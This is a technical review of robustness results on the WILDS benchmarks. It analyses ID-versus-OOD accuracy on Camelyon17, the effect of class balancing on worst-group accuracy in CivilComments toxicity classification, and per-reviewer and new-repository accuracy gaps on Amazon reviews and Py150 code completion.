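Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can move in opposite directions on Camelyon17. Underspecification alone would not explain this, because it would leave the two unrelated.

One study started from the ten DenseNets that the WILDS researchers had trained. It retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes, using ten seeds for each number of passes, which gave 1,000 models. The last layer's seed made little difference, but the number of passes did. For nearly every DenseNet, the versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy, though the differences in ID accuracy were small.

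To get a wider range of models, Teney and colleagues then trained 24 last layers at a time and added a penalty for similarity between them:

total loss = classification loss + λ · Σ_x Σ_{i<j} ∇g_i(x) · ∇g_j(x).

The gradient ∇g_i(x) shows which features classifier i responds to on patch x. The product of two gradients is large if both classifiers respond to the same features in the same way, so penalising this product pushes them to use different features. Among the 24,000 models trained this way, out-of-distribution accuracy first rose with in-distribution accuracy, then fell as in-distribution accuracy rose further.

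They call this misspecification, meaning that the training objective favours models that transfer less well. In an underspecified problem, the objective doesn't distinguish between models that will transfer well and models that won't.

For example, suppose a model estimates a quantity y from two measurements, each equal to y plus independent noise. The noise in the first has a variance of 1 at every hospital. The noise in the second has a variance of 0.25 at the training hospitals but 9 at a new one. If the model takes a weighted average of the two measurements, the weights that minimise the mean squared error at the training hospitals are 0.2 and 0.8.

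| Measurements used | Mean squared error, training hospitals | Mean squared error, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both, weighted 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 5.8 |

Adding the second measurement cuts the error at the training hospitals by four-fifths but makes it almost six times as large at the new one. Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression. Adding a feature lowers the error in the training setting and raises it in the new one if the feature's relation to the answer changes enough between the two.

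They also explain how other researchers could miss the downward trend. When they plotted only the models trained for ten passes and combined all ten DenseNets in one graph, the points formed a vertical line because the models had similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. This looks like pure underspecification. The downward trend appears only when one follows a single DenseNet through training.

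This fits the earlier result that choosing models by ID accuracy lowered accuracy at the test hospital. But most of the evidence concerns the last layer of ten closely related networks. The clearest patterns come from models that the researchers deliberately made different, so the evidence doesn't prove that every tumour detector must give up accuracy at familiar hospitals to do well at new ones. Teney and colleagues note that methods with extra knowledge of the task had beaten both their best ID and best OOD scores.

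### Colour, architecture and similar patches

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) examines the instability across 461 models trained on Camelyon17, including many architectures besides DenseNet. ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy almost perfectly on several other datasets, but Camelyon17 models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the test hospital.

The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight-line relationship with ID accuracy accounts for.

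| Training | R², single runs | R², averages over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random colour changes | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging over ten seeds made no difference to R², though it should have raised it considerably if seeds caused all the scatter in the first row. Some architectures or settings must therefore do consistently better at this hospital than their ID accuracy would suggest. The stopping point also matters. R² for the averages was 0.77 when the researchers stopped each run at its best ID validation score, but 0.46 when they used the OOD validation set. They leave the reason to future work.

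Random colour changes during training, designed to imitate the differences between hospitals, raised average OOD accuracy and greatly reduced its variation. This is the best evidence that colour causes much of the instability. Single runs still differed widely, but averaging over ten seeds removed most of these differences. All the models trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, so the result may not hold for weaker models.

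Another possible cause is that many of the patches are similar. Patches from one slide share the same tissue and staining, so a model that misreads the slide's colours can get thousands of patches wrong at once. *Accuracy on the Line* tests this idea with ordinary photos of aeroplanes and cats. Its test sets contained 10,000 images, made by altering copies of a few originals. OOD accuracy varied widely between models when there were only one or two originals per class, and much less when there were 100 or more. Similar images in the training set had much less effect. This is only a simulation, but it suggests that some of the instability comes from having just ten test slides.

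More recent results are still unstable. Hong trained DenseNet-121 with ERM for ten passes instead of five and got an accuracy of 63.9 ± 11.3% over five seeds. This is 6.4 points below the original average, but the variation is so large that the difference could easily be due to chance. Eight other existing methods in the same study had spreads of 4.1 to 14.7 points. Only Hong's own method, which trains on difficult but realistic changes in staining, was much steadier, at ± 1.6 points. This also suggests that colour is a major cause, although five seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread.

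Researchers also use different training procedures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes experiments with the Adam optimizer and batches of 200 patches, whereas Koh and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent and batches of 32. When two papers report different accuracies on Camelyon17, the cause may be the method, the training procedure or the random seeds.

### How much can one hospital with ten slides establish?

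The test set looks large. If its 85,054 patches were independent, the standard error of an accuracy of 70.3% would be only 0.16 points. But similar patches carry less information. For slides with m patches each, a common approximation for the effective number of independent patches is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ),

where n is the total number of patches and ρ is the correlation between a model's errors on two patches from the same slide. The test slides have about 8,500 patches each on average. If ρ is 0.01, the test set is worth about 990 independent patches, and the standard error is 1.5 points. If ρ is 0.1, it is worth about 100, and the standard error is 4.6 points. Nobody has reported ρ for these models, so these figures only illustrate how much it matters. Slides with larger tumours also contribute more patches, which gives some slides more influence than others.

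More seeds can't reduce this uncertainty, because every run is tested on the same ten slides. ERM's standard error of 2.0 points measures how precisely ten runs estimate the average accuracy on those slides, not how accurate the models would be on ten other slides from the same hospital.

The results are even weaker evidence about hospitals in general, because one test hospital isn't enough to estimate how much accuracy varies from one hospital to another. ERM scored 84.9% at the validation hospital, 14.6 points higher than at the test hospital. That comparison exaggerates the difference between hospitals, because Koh and colleagues selected the models by their validation scores and chose the test hospital because its slides looked unusual. Still, they conclude that testing at a single new hospital may not be enough.

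Researchers could run a stronger test on the same slides by leaving out each of the five hospitals in turn, training on the others, and reporting all five results. This would show whether CORAL does worse than ERM at most hospitals or only at this one. It would still cover only Dutch hospitals, with ten slides from each. The original Camelyon17 collection has 1,000 slides, but pathologists outlined the tumours on only these 50.

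The accuracy score also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a model makes. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) notes that missed tumours carry the highest clinical risk. With equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, a model with 70.3% accuracy could miss 59% of the tumour patches and raise no false alarms, or find every tumour patch and wrongly flag 59% of the normal ones.

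## What explains the gains on toxic comment classification?

CivilComments is the only WILDS dataset on which CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all beat standard training. Nearly all of the gain came from sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, which doesn't require knowing which identities the comments mention. Most later methods have also scored around 70% on the worst group.

### The comments and their groups

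The dataset has about 450,000 comments on online articles from the Civil Comments platform. At least ten crowdworkers reviewed each comment, and a majority vote decided whether it counts as toxic. Crowdworkers also voted on which of the eight identities each comment mentions. Koh and colleagues randomly divided the articles, rather than individual comments, into three sets, with 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing.

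The score is a model's lowest accuracy across sixteen groups, with one group of toxic comments and one of non-toxic comments for each identity. With only one group per identity, the score would miss bias in the kind of mistakes a model makes. A model could be equally accurate on comments about Black people and comments about Christians, but mostly flag harmless comments about Black people and miss toxic ones about Christians.

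In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) counted the training comments by label and identity. About 60% mention none of the eight identities. These comments affect a model's average accuracy but belong to none of the sixteen groups.

### How a mention becomes a sign of toxicity

In the training data, 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. The rate also differs between identities. In the test set, which has similar proportions, it ranges from 9.4% for comments that mention Christians to 31.5% for those that mention Black people.

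A model that minimizes its average loss will use these differences. If the wording of a comment and the identity it mentions are separate pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is toxic:

P(toxic | comment) / P(non-toxic | comment) = [P(wording | toxic) / P(wording | non-toxic)] · [P(toxic | identity) / P(non-toxic | identity)]

The last factor is 0.10 for Christians and 0.46 for Black people. The model therefore flags a comment that mentions Christians only if its wording is at least about ten times as common in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones. For a comment that mentions Black people, the threshold is 2.2 times. As a result, the model will tend to flag harmless comments about Black people and miss toxic comments about Christians.

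One non-toxic comment in the dataset reads, "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" Its wording is mild, but comments that mention either of these identities are among the most likely to be toxic. Because toxicity rates for each identity are similar in the test set, a model that relies on them has higher average accuracy there too. Its accuracy falls only in the groups where the identity suggests the wrong label.

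### How much came from class balance?

Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT, with five seeds per method. With ERM, the models averaged 92.2% accuracy overall but only 56.0% on the worst group. A model that never flagged anything would have an overall accuracy of about 88.7%, because that share of the training comments is non-toxic. Accuracy was lower on toxic comments than on non-toxic ones, and it was 57.4% on toxic comments that mention other religions.

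The researchers then tried sampling the two classes equally, and also sampling equally from four groups defined by the label and whether the comment mentions Black people. CORAL, IRM and the Group DRO model in the main WILDS results all used these four groups.

| Method | Equal sampling of | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 92.2 (0.1) | 56.0 (3.6) |
| Reweighting | Two classes | 89.8 (0.4) | 69.2 (0.9) |
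| Group DRO | Two classes | 90.2 (0.3) | 69.1 (1.8) |
| Reweighting | Four groups | 89.2 (0.6) | 66.2 (1.2) |
| CORAL | Four groups | 88.7 (0.5) | 65.6 (1.3) |
| IRM | Four groups | 88.8 (0.7) | 66.3 (2.1) |
| Group DRO | Four groups | 89.9 (0.5) | 70.0 (2.0) |

Group DRO on the four groups beat ERM by 14.0 points. Balancing the two classes alone beat ERM by 13.2 points, and the remaining 0.8 is less than one standard error. CORAL and IRM scored within a point of plain reweighting on the same groups, so their penalties had no measurable effect.

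Group DRO's changing weights may have some effect. With four groups, Group DRO scored 3.8 points higher than plain reweighting, a difference of about 3.7 standard errors. But plain reweighting scored 3.0 points lower with four groups than with two classes, so Group DRO mostly recovered a loss that the finer division had caused. That loss did not appear on the validation comments, where reweighting scored 66.6% with four groups and 65.9% with two classes.

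One possible reason for the loss on the test set is repetition. Toxic comments that mention Black people make up about 1% of the data but a quarter of the training examples when the four groups have equal shares. Koh and colleagues also trained Group DRO with 512 domains, one for each combination of the label and the eight identities, but it performed about as well as their other Group DRO models.

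Koh and colleagues argue that the penalties had little effect partly because tuning chose the lowest penalty weight for both methods. But CORAL's weight of 10 was the highest in the range they report searching, so this argument may not apply to CORAL. CORAL's results closely match those of plain reweighting whether or not the argument holds.

### Class balance as a lower threshold

A classifier normally flags a comment if it estimates that the probability of toxicity, p, is above 50%. Equal sampling of the classes multiplies the odds of toxicity by 88.7/11.3, or about 7.8. An ideal model would then flag a comment when

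7.8 · p / (1 − p) > 1,

which is true when p is above about 11%. In principle, one could get the same decisions from an ERM model by lowering its threshold from 50% to 11%. This explains how a method that ignores identities can raise the worst-group score so much. The ERM models did worst on toxic comments, and a lower threshold catches more of those.

A lower threshold also produces more false alarms, especially for identities with a high rate of toxicity. With balanced classes, an ideal model flags a comment about Black people even if its wording is three times as common in non-toxic comments as in toxic ones. It flags a comment about Christians only if the wording is at least slightly more common in toxic comments.

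Group DRO's results on the two classes fit this pattern. The table combines its accuracies with the number of test comments in each group. The last column gives the model's precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic.

| Identity mentioned | Toxic share of comments (%) | Accuracy on non-toxic comments (%) | Accuracy on toxic comments (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9.4 | 92.6 | 69.2 | 49 |
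| Female | 13.8 | 90.0 | 73.7 | 54 |
| Other religions | 14.9 | 87.4 | 72.0 | 50 |
| Male | 15.4 | 88.4 | 75.1 | 54 |
| Muslim | 23.3 | 80.7 | 72.1 | 53 |
| LGBTQ | 27.5 | 76.0 | 73.7 | 54 |
| White | 28.2 | 73.4 | 78.8 | 54 |
| Black | 31.5 | 72.2 | 79.6 | 57 |

When a larger share of the comments mentioning a group are toxic, the model is almost always less accurate on the non-toxic ones. It wrongly flags 27.8% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people and 7.4% of those that mention Christians.

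### Why the worst group keeps changing

The worst-group score does not show which group did worst, and that group can change. In this table, the lowest accuracy is on toxic comments that mention Christians, whereas Koh and colleagues single out toxic comments about other religions as a weak point for ERM. A model that flags too many comments as toxic is instead weak on non-toxic ones. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a single run in which the worst group was non-toxic comments that mention Black people, at 44.0%.

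Training a model to do better on one group can make it worse on others. Koh and colleagues chose the four-group division because non-toxic comments about Black people had the lowest accuracy of any non-toxic group. Training on these four groups slightly improved accuracy on comments that mention Black people, but reduced it on some other groups, including non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. The division pools those comments with all others that don't mention Black people, so training does nothing specific to maintain accuracy on them.

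How the data is divided into groups therefore determines which mistakes a method can correct. According to Koh and colleagues, Adragna and co-workers had earlier shown that IRM could help minority groups on a simplified version of the data, with artificial training and test environments. IRM's result on WILDS doesn't contradict this, because the four groups may not separate the misleading cues as those environments did.

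### Methods that infer or balance the groups

Later researchers looked for ways to improve accuracy on the worst group without identity labels for every training comment. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that first trains an ERM model briefly and collects the training examples it gets wrong. The method then trains a new model on a dataset in which each of those examples appears several times. It needs identity labels only on the validation set, to choose its settings.

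*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tests a different idea, that ERM already learns useful features but combines them badly. The method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains BERT with ERM, discards the last layer and fits a new one on a balanced sample of the validation comments. Because a comment can belong to several groups, DFR assigns each comment to the smallest group that contains it.

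Idrissi and colleagues compared such methods with simple balancing. They tried 50 random combinations of settings per method, with five runs for each. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, with 16 combinations of settings per algorithm. In the results below, neither the training nor the validation data had identity labels, so methods that normally balance groups could only balance classes.

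| Study | Method | Groups in the score | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ERM | Official sixteen | 57.4 |
| | Just Train Twice | Official sixteen | 69.3 |
| | Group DRO, trained on four groups | Official sixteen | 69.9 |
| *Last Layer Re-Training* | ERM | Official sixteen | 55.6 (0.6) |
| | DFR | Official sixteen | 70.1 (0.8) |
| Idrissi and colleagues | ERM | Not stated | 61.3 (2.0) |
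| | Just Train Twice | Not stated | 67.8 (1.6) |
| | Class reweighting | Not stated | 67.5 (0.6) |
| | Group reweighting | Not stated | 72.0 (1.9) |
| | Group DRO, trained on four groups | Not stated | 69.9 (1.2) |
| Yang and colleagues | ERM | Apparently the official sixteen | 63.2 (1.2) |
| | Class reweighting | Apparently the official sixteen | 59.3 (1.1) |
| | Square-root class reweighting | Apparently the official sixteen | 68.6 (1.1) |
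| | DFR, balancing classes only | Apparently the official sixteen | 64.4 (0.1) |

Just Train Twice probably works on this dataset because it finds the toxic comments. Liu and colleagues report that the mistakes of the first model included 96.9% of the worst group, which made up 0.9% of the training data and 7.8% of the mistakes. The mistakes therefore amounted to

96.9% · 0.9% / 7.8% ≈ 11.2%

of the training data, and 11.3% of the training comments are toxic. The worst group must also consist of toxic comments, since every non-toxic group is larger than 2% of the data. These figures are what we would expect if the first model labelled nearly everything non-toxic. Repeating its mistakes would then be almost the same as reweighting the classes. Liu and colleagues themselves acknowledge that simple label balancing does about as well as Group DRO on CivilComments.

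It is harder to tell how much balancing the identities contributed to DFR's 14.5-point gain over ERM, because DFR's sample balances the classes at the same time. The result shows that the ERM model's features contained enough information to reach 70%. Average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%, a larger drop than class reweighting caused in WILDS.

### Results that complicate the explanation

Two studies suggest that class balance does not explain all of the gains. In one, by Idrissi and colleagues, reweighting the classes gained 6.2 points over ERM, and reweighting the groups gained another 4.5, about five standard errors. Identity labels therefore seem to have helped more than they did in WILDS. Class reweighting was also sensitive to its settings. Its five best combinations of settings had worst-group accuracies from 52.6% to 68.3%, compared with 71.4% to 72.0% for group reweighting.

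How the classes are balanced also matters. When Idrissi and colleagues balanced them by discarding non-toxic comments instead of reweighting, the score dropped to 51.2%, well below ERM. The smaller training set can't fully explain the drop, because discarding comments until all groups were equal left even fewer comments and gave 71.8%. They suggest that discarding by class may leave too few examples from rare groups.

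Yang and colleagues found that full class reweighting scored 3.9 points below ERM. A milder version, which weights each class by the inverse square root of its size, scored 5.4 points above ERM. Full reweighting may lower the threshold so far that false alarms on comments about some identities become the main problem.

Their ERM model also had less room to improve, because they chose settings by accuracy on the worse of the two classes, which already favours models that catch toxic comments. On CivilComments, choosing by overall accuracy instead gave worst-group scores that were on average 13.7 points below the best available choice, compared with 3.2 points for choosing by the worse class. Choosing a better stopping point and settings may therefore give much of the benefit of balancing the classes.

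### Which scores can we compare?

Official WILDS scores use the sixteen groups, but these groups overlap, so some methods can't train on them directly. Liu and colleagues therefore trained Group DRO on four groups, defined by the label and whether the comment mentions any identity, but still scored it on the sixteen. Their ERM score of 57.4% and the 55.6% in *Last Layer Re-Training* are both close to the 56.0% in WILDS, as we would expect from similar models and the same groups.

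Idrissi and colleagues also used this four-group version to train Group DRO, but they don't clearly state which groups their reported scores use. If they scored models on the four groups, rare identities such as other religions would be merged into a much larger group, and poor performance on them might not affect the result. *Last Layer Re-Training* quotes their results for group subsampling on three other datasets but leaves CivilComments blank. The 72.0% that Idrissi and colleagues report is therefore not clearly better than the other studies' 70%.

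*Change is Hard* uses a test set of 71,854 comments, far fewer than the official 133,782 but exactly the sum of the sixteen official group sizes. It therefore appears to count each comment once for every identity it mentions and to omit comments that mention none. Although its groups match the official ones, its training data differ. The training set has 148,304 entries, and its largest group has only 31,282, so it also appears to omit comments that mention no identity. This makes toxic comments more common in training, which may be another reason ERM did better and full reweighting helped less.

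Even with the official groups, scores depend on the type of model. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses the official test set and all sixteen groups, but its classifier works on counts of short word sequences rather than on BERT's features, so its scores would be a poor guide to progress since 2021. *ProME* (2026) uses BERT and needs no identity labels for the training comments, but it refits the last layer on group-balanced data when it evaluates candidate models. Its gains can therefore also combine the effects of balancing and the new method.

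### What the remaining gap may contain

With Group DRO on the two classes, average accuracy was still 21 points above worst-group accuracy. Much of this gap is between toxic and non-toxic comments, not between identities. Pooled accuracy is about 75% on the toxic groups, and accuracy on toxic comments about Christians is only 6 points lower. Pooled accuracy is about 86% on the non-toxic groups, and accuracy on non-toxic comments about Black people is 14 points lower. The differences between identities are therefore larger among non-toxic comments, even though the official score came from a toxic group.

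Disagreement among annotators may limit any model's accuracy. Suppose 60% of all potential reviewers would call a comment toxic, and eleven reviewers chosen at random vote on it. The majority will call it toxic only 75% of the time, so even a model that knew the true 60% couldn't match the label more often than that. Koh and colleagues didn't measure whether such disagreement is more frequent for some identities.

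*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) finds that a BERT-based model's accuracy is 1.3% lower on comments that mention women than on the rest. Statistical tests suggest that a different mix of comments causes the drop (p = 0.00), and find no evidence that the relation between the text and the label changes (p = 0.83). The comments that mention women may differ in topic. The results are a reason to doubt that labelling differs much for comments about women, but the drop is small, and the same may not hold for comments about race or sexuality.

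Chance accounts for a little of the gap. Only 520 toxic test comments mention other religions, so an accuracy of 70% on them has a standard error of 2.0 points. The worst-group score is also biased downwards because it is the lowest of sixteen uncertain estimates. If the groups were independent and a model were truly 75% accurate on each, we would expect a worst-group score of about 73%.

The metric also gives equal weight to error rates in groups of toxic and harmless comments, although harmless comments are far more common. A website might weight these errors differently. As a result of the equal weighting, only slightly more than half of the comments that the model flags are toxic for most identities. Across the models they tested, Yang and colleagues found that higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower worst-case precision.

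Precision is also fairly even across identities, between 49% and 57%, while the rate of false alarms on harmless comments differs almost fourfold. This might be acceptable to a moderator who wants flags to be equally likely to be correct for every identity, but perhaps not to someone whose harmless comment about being Black is removed. If toxicity rates differ across identities and predictions are imperfect, a single model generally can't equalize both measures, so closing the gap in worst-group accuracy can make precision less even.

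Sending doubtful comments to human moderators may not solve the problem. Koh and colleagues cite work by Jones and co-workers in which letting a model abstain when it was unsure could make its results on minority groups even worse. A model that has learned to treat an identity as evidence of toxicity may make mistakes with high confidence, and those mistakes would never reach a moderator.

The groups are too small for a test-to-test comparison, which would show how much of the gap better training could close. Collecting more comments about the rarer identities, and recording every reviewer's vote, would help separate the effects of limited data from those of disagreement over the labels.

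## How well do models serve new reviewers and new code repositories?

Amazon and Py150 have thousands of small domains, one for each reviewer or code repository. On Amazon, models trained the standard way are only about three points less accurate on new reviewers. The wide variation in accuracy between reviewers, even those in the training set, is a larger problem. On Py150, accuracy on class and method names is 7.5 points lower in new repositories than in familiar ones.

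### The reviewers and their reviews

In the Amazon task, a model predicts a review's star rating, from one to five, using the review's text. Koh and colleagues removed very long reviews and texts that occurred more than once, then drew reviewers at random from people with at least 150 reviews left. The results therefore concern unusually prolific reviewers.

| Set | Reviewers | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
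| Training | 1,252 | 245,502 |
| ID validation | 626 of the training reviewers | 46,950 |
| ID test | 626 of the training reviewers | 46,950 |
| OOD validation | 1,334 new reviewers | 100,050 |
| OOD test | 1,334 other new reviewers | 100,050 |

The training set has an average of 196 reviews per reviewer, and each validation or test set has exactly 75 per reviewer.

Other parts of the WILDS paper give different numbers of reviewers. The main text gives 5,008 training reviewers, and an overview figure lists 2,586 reviewers in total. The table is correct, since Sagawa and colleagues count 3,920 reviewers with labelled data, which equals 1,252 + 1,334 + 1,334. The total of 2,586 equals 1,252 + 1,334, so it apparently omits one of the two groups of new reviewers. The 5,008 probably comes from the first release of the dataset, since *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes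 a version with 1.4 million reviews by 7,676 people, 5,008 of them in the training set.

### Most of the gap is between people

Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT for up to three passes through the reviews. The table shows average accuracy and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, both in percent.

| Method | Average, familiar reviewers | 10th percentile, familiar reviewers | Average, new reviewers | 10th percentile, new reviewers |
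|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.7 (0.1) | 57.3 (0.0) | 71.9 (0.1) | 53.8 (0.8) |
| CORAL | 73.4 (0.2) | 55.1 (0.4) | 71.1 (0.3) | 52.9 (0.8) |
| IRM | 72.9 (0.2) | 54.7 (0.0) | 70.5 (0.3) | 52.4 (0.8) |
| Group DRO | 72.5 (0.3) | 55.8 (1.0) | 70.0 (0.5) | 53.3 (0.0) |
| Label reweighting | 70.7 (0.4) | 54.4 (0.4) | 68.6 (0.6) | 52.0 (0.0) |

For new reviewers, ERM's 10th-percentile accuracy is 18.1 points below its average accuracy. For familiar reviewers, the difference is 17.4 points, so nearly all of the official gap exists even without a change of reviewers. Accuracy is lower for new reviewers than for familiar ones by 2.8 points on average and 3.5 points at the 10th percentile. Harder reviews are unlikely to explain this drop, because reviewers were assigned to the sets at random.

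Among new reviewers, the gap between average and 10th-percentile accuracy is 16.7 points for group DRO and 18.1 for ERM, but group DRO's gap is smaller only because its average fell further than its 10th percentile did. Group DRO is designed to help the training domains with the highest loss, yet it also did worse than ERM at the 10th percentile of reviewers seen in training. Giving high-loss reviewers more weight can't help if their ratings are hard to predict from their reviews.

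Label reweighting lowered all four scores, so the differences between reviewers are not simply a result of some ratings being rare.

### How much of the spread is chance?

Part of the spread comes from chance, because each reviewer has only 75 test reviews. If the model's true accuracy were 71.9% for everyone, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy would be

√(0.719 · 0.281 / 75) = 0.052, or 5.2 points.

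In a bell curve, the 10th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below the average. Here that gives

71.9 − 1.28 · 5.2 = 65.2%,

close to the 65.4% that Koh and colleagues calculated.

The 11.6 points that chance leaves unexplained understate the real differences between reviewers, because independent sources of variation don't simply add up. Their squares do:

(measured spread)² = (real spread)² + (chance spread)².

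If measured accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, the 18.1-point gap between the average and the 10th percentile implies a standard deviation of 18.1/1.28, or 14.1 points. Removing sampling noise, which has a standard deviation of 5.2 points, leaves a real spread of √(14.1² − 5.2²), or about 13.1 points. That would put the 10th percentile at about 55%, so the official score would rise by only a point or so with thousands of test reviews per person. The model does serve some people much worse than others, and its measured accuracy for individual new reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%.

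The small number of reviews per reviewer makes it hard to compare methods. One review out of 75 is worth 1.33 points, so the accuracy of the reviewer at the 10th percentile changes in steps of that size, for example from 53.3% to 54.7%. Three runs with scores of 53.3, 53.3 and 54.7 would give ERM's reported 53.8 (0.8), and three runs that all scored 53.3 would give Group DRO's 53.3 (0.0). ERM's lead at the 10th percentile may therefore come from one more correct review in one run. Average accuracy is more informative, and Group DRO's is 1.9 points lower than ERM's, a gap of more than six standard errors.

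### Different ratings for the same words

Part of the real difference may come from rating habits. One reviewer in the dataset complains that the colour of some shoes fades very quickly but still gives five stars. Another says a product works well but tilts forward a little, and gives it four.

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, study problems of this kind, where the best prediction for the same input differs between domains. Suppose half of all reviewers give a certain kind of lukewarm review four stars 80% of the time and five stars otherwise, while the other half do the reverse. A model given only the text can reach 50% accuracy, and one also given the type of reviewer can reach 80%.

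They prove that information about the domain can raise the best possible accuracy by at least

γ · ε / 2.

Here γ is the smallest gap in probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely, given the text and the information about the domain. ε is the probability that two independent draws of that information make different answers most likely for the same text. In the example, γ is 0.6 and ε is 0.5, so the guaranteed gain is 15 points, while the actual gain is 30.

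CORAL, IRM and Group DRO use reviewer labels only during training. At test time they predict from the text alone, so they have the same limit as ERM. IRM's goal of finding features with one best classifier for all reviewers is especially unsuitable here. If reviewers use the same words for different ratings, those words don't provide such features.

To test the idea on Amazon, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned nomic-embed-text-v1.5, a newer text model that accepts longer inputs than BERT. They gave it the review to be rated, along with 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings.

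| Input | Average accuracy (%) | 10th percentile (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The review alone | 72.2 (1.1) | 55.1 (0.8) |
| The review and 20 others by the same person | 73.4 (0.1) | 56.4 (0.8) |

The gain of 1.3 points at the 10th percentile equals one more correct review out of 75. If each score is an average of three runs, as seems likely from the numbers, the gain is about two standard errors, which is modest evidence that a person's other reviews help. The theory allows much larger gains, but unrated reviews may contain little information about how generous someone is with stars.

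### More ratings help only a little

An experiment by Sagawa and colleagues comes closer to showing how much better a model could do with data from the test reviewers. They added 268,761 other reviews by those reviewers (about 200 per person), with their ratings, to the training set.

| Training data | Average accuracy (%) | 10th percentile (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official training set | 72.0 (0.1) | 54.2 (0.8) |
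| With 268,761 rated reviews by the test reviewers | 73.6 (0.1) | 56.4 (0.8) |
| With 2,927,841 rated reviews by other people | 73.1 (0.1) | 54.7 (0.0) |

Even after training on the test reviewers' own ratings, the model was 17.2 percentage points less accurate for the reviewer at the 10th percentile than on average. Training on almost thirteen times as much data, with reviews by 21,694 other people, barely changed accuracy at the 10th percentile, so more data of the same kind is unlikely to close the gap.

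These results don't rule out rating habits as a major cause. The model received only the text of each test review, so it could apply a reviewer's habits only if the style or subject matter identified the reviewer. Giving the model the reviewer's earlier reviews and ratings at prediction time would test this more directly. Koh and colleagues also suggest methods that adapt predictions to each user.

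*Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2025) tested eight language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received five of a user's past reviews with their ratings and predicted the user's rating of another item from its description. They didn't receive the user's review of that item, which is the only input in the WILDS task.

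Adding the text of past reviews to the ratings improved the ranking of predictions for all eight models on all three datasets. But on Amazon books, the models did worse than a rule that predicts the average of the user's five past ratings. Ryu and Yanaka note that most ratings there are at or near the maximum, which favours simple rules. Their results suggest that past ratings are a strong baseline for any personalized method, but don't show how well these models would do on WILDS.

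### Code completion in new repositories

In Py150, the model predicts the next token of a Python file, such as a name, keyword or bracket, from the tokens before it. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGPT, a language model already trained on code, using blocks of 256 tokens.

| Set | Repositories | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,477 | 79,866 |
| ID validation | Training repositories | 5,000 |
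| ID test | Training repositories | 20,000 |
| OOD validation | 261 new repositories | 5,160 |
| OOD test | 2,471 other new repositories | 39,974 |

The official score counts only the names of classes and methods, about 12% of the tokens in the OOD test set. Koh and colleagues chose them because earlier research found that developers mainly use code completion for such names. Punctuation makes up about a third of the tokens, and including it would make the score a weaker measure of how useful the tool is.

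| Method | Names, familiar repositories (%) | Names, new repositories (%) | Gap (points) | All tokens, new repositories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.4 (0.4) | 67.9 (0.1) | 7.5 | 69.6 (0.1) |
| CORAL | 70.6 (0.0) | 65.9 (0.1) | 4.7 | 67.9 (0.0) |
| IRM | 67.3 (1.1) | 64.3 (0.2) | 3.0 | 66.4 (0.1) |
| Group DRO | 70.8 (0.0) | 65.9 (0.1) | 4.9 | 67.9 (0.0) |

ERM's accuracy on names was 68.0% in the new validation repositories and 67.9% in the new test repositories. This similarity supports the assumption that large random sets of repositories are about equally hard, so the 7.5-point gap is probably a good measure of how much accuracy the model loses in unfamiliar code.

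On all tokens, accuracy drops only 4.9 points, from 74.5% to 69.6%. Koh and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to punctuation and keywords, which programmers use in much the same way across repositories.

### Why repository-specific names are hard

Some names are common to many projects. A model can learn from thousands of repositories that "linalg" or "max" may follow "np." in code that imports the NumPy library as "np". In another training example, the code creates an object called "gateway" from a package called "easyrec", and the next name is "get_item_type". A model trained on other files from that repository may have learned this method. In a new repository, an equally obscure method may be defined in a different file and not appear anywhere in the 256-token block.

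Class and method names specific to one repository could explain the whole 7.5-point gap, even if they were a small share of all class and method names. If they made up a fifth, and the model predicted the rest equally well in familiar and new repositories, its accuracy on the specific names would have to be 37.5 points lower in new repositories (7.5/0.2). Koh and colleagues didn't report accuracy separately for shared and specific names, so the true share is unknown.

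This also suggests why penalties across repositories don't help. CORAL makes the features of different repositories more alike, but a web server and a statistics package call different methods, and the model needs those differences to predict the next name. IRM favours features that lead to the same best prediction in every repository, but the best name after "gateway." depends on the project. Group DRO gives more weight to the repositories with the highest loss, but their unusual names may be of little use in other repositories.

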